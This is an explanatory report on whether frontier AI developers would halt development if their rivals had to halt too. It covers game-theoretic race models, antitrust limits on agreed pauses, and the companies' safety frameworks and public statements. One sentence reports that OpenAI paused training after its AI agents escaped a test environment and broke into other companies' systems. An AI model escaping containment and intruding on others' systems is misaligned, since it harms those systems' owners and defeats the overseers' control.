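# Industry-wide AI halts: would developers stop if their rivals had to stop too, and may they agree to it?

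## What is an industry-wide AI halt, and how could one come about?

An industry-wide AI halt is a stop to some specified part of AI development, such as the training of larger models, that applies to all the leading companies at the same time. It can last for a fixed period or until the companies meet a condition, such as a safety standard. Researchers, campaigners and, recently, some heads of AI companies have argued that the world may need at least the option of a halt, because AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them. These companies compete, so one that stops alone may lose its place to another. A halt that covered every competitor would ease that worry, at least among companies in the same country. It would not settle whether companies would obey more readily, or whether they may lawfully arrange a halt among themselves.

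The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train models that are among the most capable in existence. At the end of 2026, the leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (also known as SpaceXAI). Executives of all five and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is a set of voluntary safety commitments, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The main foreign competitors are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Many of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from the summer of 2026, described these open-weight models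 as closing the gap.

### What a halt could stop

AI development consists of several kinds of work, and a rule that stops one of them may leave the others running.

Building a new model begins with pretraining, a long and expensive computation in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Further training then shapes its skills and behavior. A halt to large training runs does not have to affect products already on the market. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic's current models stayed available when the company postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.

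Automated AI research is harder to restrict. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase. If the trend goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. A halt on training runs alone would let this research continue, and a company could apply the better methods it had developed as soon as the halt ended.

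Some proposals therefore restrict automated research directly, by making companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes 60 to 90 days for a future law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who cites Reuters. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, suggests a much longer wait. Its best guess, given in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is that companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

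A halt could also apply to release, so that a company could train a stronger model and use it for in-house research but not offer it to customers. A government could go further and restrict models that are already on sale. The US Commerce Department did something close to this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that the Council on Foreign Relations described as undefined. The simplest version of a halt proposed by Lifland and colleagues would instead let sales continue and stop only the improvement of models. One way to enforce it is to make companies use all their computing power for inference, which means running finished models for users.

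### Halt, pause and pacing

A halt is a stop to specified work, for a time or until the companies meet a condition. "Pause" is the usual word for a halt that everyone expects to end, particularly one that companies choose themselves. "Pacing" means making capabilities improve more slowly without stopping training.

The term "pacing" spread after July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei (2026) adopted the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take adequate time to align their models (make them act as their developers intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they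 had. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same essay announced the delay to Anthropic's own training run. That delay is a little hard to classify, because it is a short pause for the one run but a slower pace for the company as a whole.

Other writers distinguish pacing from a halt differently. Lifland and colleagues treat a temporary, government-ordered pause as the simplest form of pacing. Their next option would let training resume under quotas. A company might have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving about 5% for everything else. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) separates pacing from a pause, but one of the three mechanisms it describes can produce a halt. Input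 limits reduce the resources that go into development, and speed limits cap progress over a given period. Safety gates block further development until a company meets a standard, so a pacing law that used them could in effect halt a company that keeps failing.

### Three routes to a stop

One company can decide to stop (a unilateral pause), several can agree to stop together (a coordinated pause), or a government can order companies to stop (a mandated halt). Suppose a fictional company called Northgate has the best model in the United States, about three months ahead of its two domestic rivals. It plans to start a large training run in March, but its safety staff want another six months first.

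Northgate can pause the next day without anyone's permission and resume whenever it likes. But if its rivals keep working at their present speed, they will draw level about halfway through the six months. Anthropic likewise says that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is. Short pauses of this kind do happen. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause training its models after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was also its own decision, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as denying that any specific security incident prompted it.

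Northgate could instead sign an agreement with its two rivals. If all three stop for six months as agreed, Northgate keeps its three-month lead. But its position then depends on whether its rivals actually stop, which it cannot easily observe, and on what developers outside the agreement do in the meantime. The three companies also have to agree on terms. According to Anthropic, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

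The most developed scheme, by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, uses tests to answer the first two of these. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes how it would work. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are notified and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to contain it, and work resumes once the developers meet predefined safety thresholds. Some elected officials also support an agreed slowdown. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a mutually agreed pacing framework.

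Under the third route, the government orders every developer in the country to stop. Northgate again keeps its lead over its domestic rivals, and it no longer has to rely on their promises alone, since a company that breaks the order can expect a penalty. But only the government or a court can lift the order, and that may happen much later than Northgate would have chosen. Developers in China carry on as before. An order can also name a single company, as the Commerce Department's did in June 2026. If an order named only Northgate, its rivals would gain on it, as they would under a unilateral pause, and it could not end the stop itself.

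Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require a pause today with little setup time. Leicht worries less about whether politicians will act than about how they will do it. He expects that, without a well-prepared method, they would use blunt ones, such as shutting down a lab or two or banning the deployment of new models.

Competition law mainly affects the second route. The Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back new products can look very much like one. A company that stops by itself has made no agreement. The same is true of a company that obeys a binding statute, so Felstead argues that a legal mandate would largely remove the antitrust problem.

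### Complying, contesting and evading

The effect of a government order depends on how companies respond. Northgate could comply with the order, contest it or evade it. It could contest the order by suing or by lobbying politicians to withdraw it, and might well comply in the meantime. To evade the order, it would continue the restricted work in secret while claiming to have stopped. Under an agreement among companies, continuing while the others stop is called defection.

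It helps to distinguish these responses because an order that binds every rival could make some more likely and others less likely. Compliance sets Northgate back less under such an order, because it still loses six months of progress but does not lose its place to a domestic competitor.

It is less clear whether an industry-wide order would make companies more or less likely to contest it. A company that the government singles out has its own grievance, and it can recover its market position by winning in court. The June 2026 order led to what the Council on Foreign Relations called a dramatic dispute, which played out in the press. When an order covers everyone, a company that defeats it frees its competitors too, so it has less to gain from suing. But the companies also share a reason to object and can pool their money and influence.

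Evasion would probably be more tempting if rivals had to stop too. Training in secret would do little more than help Northgate keep up with rivals that were training openly, but if they had really stopped, each week of secret training would add to its lead. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous" for this reason, and adds that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. An industry-wide order could therefore increase both open compliance and hidden cheating. The balance would depend heavily on how likely cheats were to get caught.

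### The 2023 open letter

The best-known attempt at a halt relied on persuasion alone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause work for at least six months (Aguirre, 2024) on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within the first week, including Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI. The total later passed 30,000.

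The requested six-month pause was fairly narrow. The Future of Life Institute explained in its FAQ that it covered only frontier training runs by the largest development efforts, and argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

No lab paused. When the six months ended, Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed other developments, including hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Max Tegmark, the institute cofounder who had organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Felstead interprets the episode similarly, saying that no lab could be confident the others would follow if it paused.

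That may well be right, but the letter is weak evidence for it. The letter bound nobody and gave the labs no way to commit to stopping or check on one another, so it didn't test conditional compliance, the willingness to stop if rivals stop too. Some developers also had a different reason to continue. Amodei wrote in 2026 that slowing down had made "little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. A company with this view would presumably have kept training even if guaranteed that every rival would stop.

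## Why does a developer hesitate to stop alone, and what changes when all must stop?

A developer that stops work gives up some progress, and how much this hurts the developer depends on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to compare the options. Suppose that Northgate, the fictional company from the previous section, has only one rival, Calloway. Each must decide whether to stop a risky line of work or race ahead with it, without knowing what the other will choose.

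The payoffs below are in arbitrary units and cover everything a firm cares about, including its profits, market position and exposure to a disaster. If both firms stop, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because neither gains on the other and the danger grows. If only one stops, it gets 1 and the firm that races gets 4. Each cell gives Northgate's payoff first.

| | Calloway stops | Calloway races |
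|---|---|---|
| **Northgate stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Northgate races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Northgate gets 1 more by racing than by stopping, whatever Calloway does. If Calloway stops, Northgate gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If Calloway races, Northgate gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Calloway faces the same choice, so both firms race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios applied to the AI labs. Promising each other to stop does not solve the problem, because each firm would still gain 1 by breaking its promise.

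A penalty for racing can make stopping the better choice. Let e be the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government detects the violation. Racing now brings Northgate 4 − e if Calloway stops and 2 − e if Calloway races, while stopping still brings 3 or 1. Northgate therefore does better by stopping once e exceeds 1, whatever Calloway does. With a fine of 5 and a 10% chance of detection, e is only 0.5, so Northgate would still race. If inspectors raised the chance of detection to 30%, e would be 1.5 and Northgate would stop. The government could raise the fine instead, but a company cannot pay more than it owns.

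### What an order on both firms changes

Suppose first that the government orders only Northgate to stop. Calloway keeps racing, so Northgate gets 1 if it obeys. If Northgate persuades a court to strike down the order, both firms race and Northgate gets 2, so it has a reason to sue.

If the order covers both firms, each gets 3 by obeying. If a court struck it down for everyone, each would go back to 2, so a successful challenge would leave Northgate worse off. A private exemption that left only Calloway bound would raise Northgate from 3 to 4, and so would undetected evasion.

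| Northgate's payoff, before any penalty | Order on Northgate alone | Order on both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate obeys | 1 | 3 |
| A court strikes the order down for everyone | 2 | 2 |
| Northgate gets a private exemption or cheats undetected | 2 | 4 |

Companies under an industry-wide order would therefore probably put less effort into fighting the order and more into shaping its wording, such as which training runs it covers and whether it exempts military work. Some might even lobby for the order. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who has built a model of the AI race with two colleagues, argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

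Ordering Calloway to stop too doesn't reduce the penalty the government needs. Cheating is worth 1 to Northgate under either order, so e has to exceed 1 in both cases. It may even have to be higher under the industry-wide order. If a secret lead over a rival that had really stopped were worth 5 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 2 to Northgate, and e would have to exceed 2.

### When trust is enough

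All this depends on the payoff from racing alone. Suppose it is 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the work is so dangerous that the racer might not survive a failure. Northgate's best choice is then to do whatever Calloway does. If Calloway stops, Northgate gets 3 by stopping and 2.5 by racing. If Calloway races, Northgate still gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping.

Game theorists call this an assurance problem, or a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. If Northgate trusts Calloway to stop, it will stop too without the threat of a penalty. If p is the probability that Calloway stops, Northgate gets an average payoff of 1 + 2p from stopping and 2 + 0.5p from racing, so stopping is better when p is above two thirds.

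In an assurance problem with an e of 0.5, Northgate will stop if it is at least one third sure that Calloway will too. In the original example, the prisoner's dilemma, the same penalty would not make Northgate stop even if it were certain that Calloway would. A lightly enforced order on both firms might therefore work in an assurance problem, provided it convinced each firm that the other would obey.

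Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described this calculation in general terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI. A firm is more likely to cooperate if it is confident that others will, if everyone gains a lot from cooperating and if everyone loses a lot when nobody does. It is also more likely to cooperate if it would lose little by cooperating alone and gain little by exploiting a rival that cooperates. By cooperation they meant maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while continuing to compete on research. A halt would go further, since firms would have to suspend some of the research itself. The three observed that any change to the payoffs or to the firms' trust that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance problem, but that the reverse does not hold. This applies directly to a halt, so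 a government that does not know which of the two it faces would be safer planning for the prisoner's dilemma.

### Which version fits AI?

Whether a developer would race while its rival pauses depends heavily on how likely a disaster is and how much the firms would mind it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, analyzes this choice in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Let q be the probability that the winner's AI escapes control and ruins everyone, W the value of winning, and D the size of the loss in a disaster. If a mutual pause leaves everyone at zero, racing against a paused rival is worthwhile only if (1 − q) × W exceeds q × D. Once q rises above W / (W + D), the race turns from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which each firm prefers to pause if its rival does.

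If a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. The formula does not include how bad it would be to come second, though people often cite that fear as the reason a pause is impossible. How bad coming second would be does affect how much trust a firm needs. If a lone stopper in the assurance example got 0 instead of 1, Northgate would have to be 80% sure that Calloway would stop, up from 67%.

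The same shift appears in an experimental game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a version from Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race runs for at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The probability that a company loses everything it has earned at the end depends on how often it chose unsafe development.

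*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the expected payoffs for companies that always play safe or always play unsafe. If an unsafe company has a 40% chance of losing everything, two safe companies get 59 each and two unsafe ones get about 41 each, while an unsafe company facing a safe one gets about 73 and leaves its rival with about 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both do better if both play safe. If the chance of losing everything is 60%, an unsafe company facing a safe one gets only about 49, less than the 59 it would get by playing safe. The game is then an assurance problem, in which each company does best by playing safe if its rival does too. The game changes from one type to the other when the chance of losing everything reaches 51.5%. Above 92.1%,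 playing safe is best even against an unsafe rival.

These thresholds are much higher than the LessWrong post's 10% or 1%, because a company in this game can lose no more than its earnings. Similarly, a real company that cared only about profit could lose at most its own value in a disaster. If it expected to gain more than that by winning, its threshold would be above 50%, however many other people the disaster would harm. An executive who also cared about those people, or about their own life, would have a much lower threshold.

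The LessWrong post's basic model also treats a disaster as equally likely whoever wins the race. Felstead points out that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. For example, suppose a lab minds a disaster nine times as much as it values winning, and thinks its own AI has a 5% chance of causing one and its rival's a 20% chance. It would still rather race alone than join a mutual pause. Two labs could both think this about each other, though at least one would be wrong.

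*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between rival economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player's payoff is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so anyone who pauses alone loses ground. The payoff leaves out the danger of losing control, which the paper regards as a more distant concern than defeat by an opponent. Without that danger, the model could hardly have produced an assurance problem. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a different conclusion about states, arguing that self-interest could lead them toward a moratorium on superintelligence.

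To see which version describes the AI companies, it would help to observe a company that has good evidence that its rivals have stopped and faces no penalty for racing. If it keeps racing, it is probably in a prisoner's dilemma. A company's public support for a halt that binds everyone is weak evidence, because in both versions each firm does better if all stop than if all race.

Without such a case, one has to look at the payoffs themselves. It would help to know how likely companies think their own models are to cause a disaster, compared with their rivals' models, and how long a technical lead lasts. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. If rivals can catch up within weeks, a company that races alone gains much less than it would from a lasting lead. A company's attitude to inspection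 is another clue. One that wants inspectors only at its rivals' sites may be hoping to cheat, while one that invites them to its own sites seems to be trying to earn its rivals' trust.

### Races with more firms and degrees of safety

In the two-firm example, a company either stops or races, but real companies also decide how carefully to race. Several formal models examine that choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, every team suffers a disaster. Teams may also dislike each other's success, a feeling the paper calls enmity. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success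 as bad as a disaster.

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. For two teams with maximum enmity, and capability varying over twice as wide a range as safety, the paper's formulas give a zero risk of disaster in that case. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and to 42% if both teams know both, because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that cutting safety a little could decide the race. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the risk can be higher if teams know only their own capability than if they know everyone's, but it is still lowest if they know neither. With five teams instead of two, the risk is 60% even if no team knows any team's capability.

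*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. Firms in that position would all be better off if someone stopped the race.

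In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer course gives its rivals reason to slow down as well, whereas in the two-firm example, Calloway's best reply is to race when Northgate stops. In the same model, extra resources such as computing power can reduce the risk of disaster in a market with few firms, because developers have more to spend on safety. Limiting those resources to slow AI could therefore increase the risk.

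*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The two-firm example helps explain how this can happen. Suppose each firm loses an extra 10 if either one races. If Northgate expects Calloway to race, it expects to lose the 10 either way, so racing still beats stopping by 1. If it expects Calloway to stop, racing would bring it −6 instead of 3. The large shared loss therefore gives Northgate a strong reason to stop, but only if it can count on Calloway to stop too. The paper's players stand to win a large prize for moving first and fear coming second, so they gain little by waiting.

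### Unequal firms that meet again and again

A game in which two identical firms each choose once arguably leaves out much of what matters. In practice, one developer is usually ahead, and each can watch what the others release and change course.

Repetition tends to make cooperation easier. Suppose Northgate and Calloway choose again every month, with the original payoffs and no government penalty. Each stops for as long as the other does, but races forever once it finds the other racing. If Northgate cheats, it gets 4 instead of 3 this month, then 2 instead of 3 in every later month. Northgate gains nothing overall by cheating if the later months together matter to it at least as much as this one. But if Calloway needs six months to notice, Northgate collects the extra 1 six times before it loses anything. Askell and colleagues accept that single-choice games make the prospects for cooperation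 look worse than they are.

*Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. A firm keeps going whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profits, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival were not advancing, because a firm that stops there can be sure its rival will follow. If they take too long to find out, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

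But faster detection does not always help. Suppose each firm also suspects that its rival would never stop. If news travels quickly, each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first, and if both wait, nobody stops. In one of the paper's numerical cases, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, they can't, and they race until disaster. Below about 0.6, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow almost at once.

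Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, later dropped the assumption that stopping is permanent and allowed one firm to start ahead. In this model, firms can race, slow down, pause and restart, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle. At low risk, the firms cannot sustain joint restraint. At intermediate risk, they can sustain either racing or pacing, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other, as in the assurance problem. At high risk, they can still sustain pacing but not all-out racing.

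The decision is more complicated when one firm is ahead. Under this model's pacing strategy, the firm that is behind races to catch up and the leader slows down to let it, provided that safety research is not too far behind. In one example, a leader that slows down for a rival that never intends to reciprocate gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race if it expects no restraint in return. A mandated halt would spare the leader that loss by freezing the gap between the firms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players take more risks when they are behind.

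Fudenberg and Koh also consider progress that a firm can hide until it releases a model. A firm that breaks its word then builds a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the delay between developing a model and releasing it is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, could in effect shorten that delay by reporting internal progress early. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their 2013 model choose only once, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to detect cheating and respond.

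But Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency is not enough when risk is low, because joint pacing fails however short the delay is. A developer that thought the danger was slight would need a penalty from outside, even if it could see everything its rivals did.

Repetition also helps only if the firms expect to keep competing. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a one-time choice. If a few months of secret work let Northgate automate its research and pull permanently ahead, Calloway would have no later round in which to punish it. With the original payoffs, only an expected penalty above 1 would then keep Northgate from racing.

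## What have AI companies said and done about stopping if rivals stop?

No leading AI company appears to have promised to halt its work if its rivals halt theirs. Anthropic came closest in June 2026, when it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also mention rivals in their safety policies, mostly to explain when they might take fewer precautions. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work without waiting for anyone else, which is in some ways more informative than their statements.

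### Rivals in the safety frameworks

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do about any they find. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated April 15, 2025) has two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model with a High capability needs safeguards before release. A Critical capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help, could bring about a new kind of severe harm. At that level, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards, and the rule makes no exception for what rivals are doing.

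Under a later clause, if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Since the clause covers Critical systems, it could presumably also shorten a halt by lowering the standard OpenAI has to meet before it resumes. The clause does not require OpenAI to respond if a rival stops.

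Google used to say more openly that its safety measures might depend on what other developers did. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated February 4, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI lab, described security as a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions do much less good if others do not take them too. For example, a thief who wants a dangerous model can steal it from whichever company guards its models least.

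Google had dropped the "may depend" wording by September 2025, when its *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.0. But as at OpenAI, rivals' weak safeguards can still lower the standard Google applies to its own models. Under version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026, Google considers other public models when it decides whether one of its own is safe enough to release. If equally capable models are already available with few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It may also judge its protection of a model's weights adequate if it matches what others do for similar models.

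According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

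The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change. If one developer paused to improve its safety while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before keeping it had ever required the company to fall behind.

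Anthropic replaced it with three narrower commitments, which depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
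| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay development and deployment as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

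The first commitment is for Anthropic to stop alone, but only while it can do so without losing its lead. The second is a kind of conditional compliance, although it depends on how safe competitors are, not on whether they have stopped. It is also easy to escape, since one careless competitor anywhere in the world would release Anthropic from it.

The table does not cover a close race against a careless rival, the situation where a halt would matter most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table. A government order that stopped the careless rival would remove Anthropic's stated reason for not promising more, but only if the rival was in the United States.

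### Asking for a way to slow down together

Anthropic's research institute addressed a pause more directly in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, writing that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic wrote that if there were systems for verifying that developers around the world had stopped or slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

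This is the closest any of these companies has come to saying it would stop if its rivals stopped. But it is a prediction about Anthropic's own behavior, and its first condition requires tools that did not exist. The essay also says that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. If Chinese developers count as near the frontier, an American halt alone would not meet that requirement. The sentence also doesn't show that Anthropic would keep to a halt, because a company that planned to cheat could have written it too.

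On July 28, employees from across the industry made a similar request in the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Senior signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Two days later, the statement had 1,273 verified names, including staff of xAI and the French company Mistral (Le360, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

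The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to wanted only the possibility of a pause later. Experts she consulted thought the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would hold every company to the same standard at the same time.

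This fits conditional compliance, but the signatories did not say what their employers would do once the tools existed, and individual employees cannot commit a company. Their support does suggest that an industry-wide halt would have allies inside the firms, which might make it harder for a firm to defect secretly.

Some executives soon went further. On July 29, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful public model, the week before he wrote this.

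### September 12, 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on a Saturday, and executives of three rival companies replied the same day. His plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this step to need government support because competition law was an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

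Evaluators can reveal that a company is moving too fast, but their presence does not slow it down. All the explicit limits on speed were in the steps that needed other companies or governments. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

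Amodei also wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, limits how much democracies can slow down (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If the companies gave up more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. So his willingness to slow down depends on China's progress as well as on what his domestic rivals do.

Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman wrote that he agreed about the need to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis, cofounder of Google DeepMind, later wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed working through. Berkowitz described this as the four biggest labs endorsing slower development, but doubted that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

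None of the three replies named a speed, a date or a condition for slowing down. Only Altman's included an action. He called the embedded evaluators a great idea and said that OpenAI would have them too (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). One company had made a commitment alone and a rival had promised within hours to match it, which is some evidence that such moves can spread, although this was also the step that would slow either company the least.

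David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, replied late that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have the government write rules that favor the companies it regulates. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

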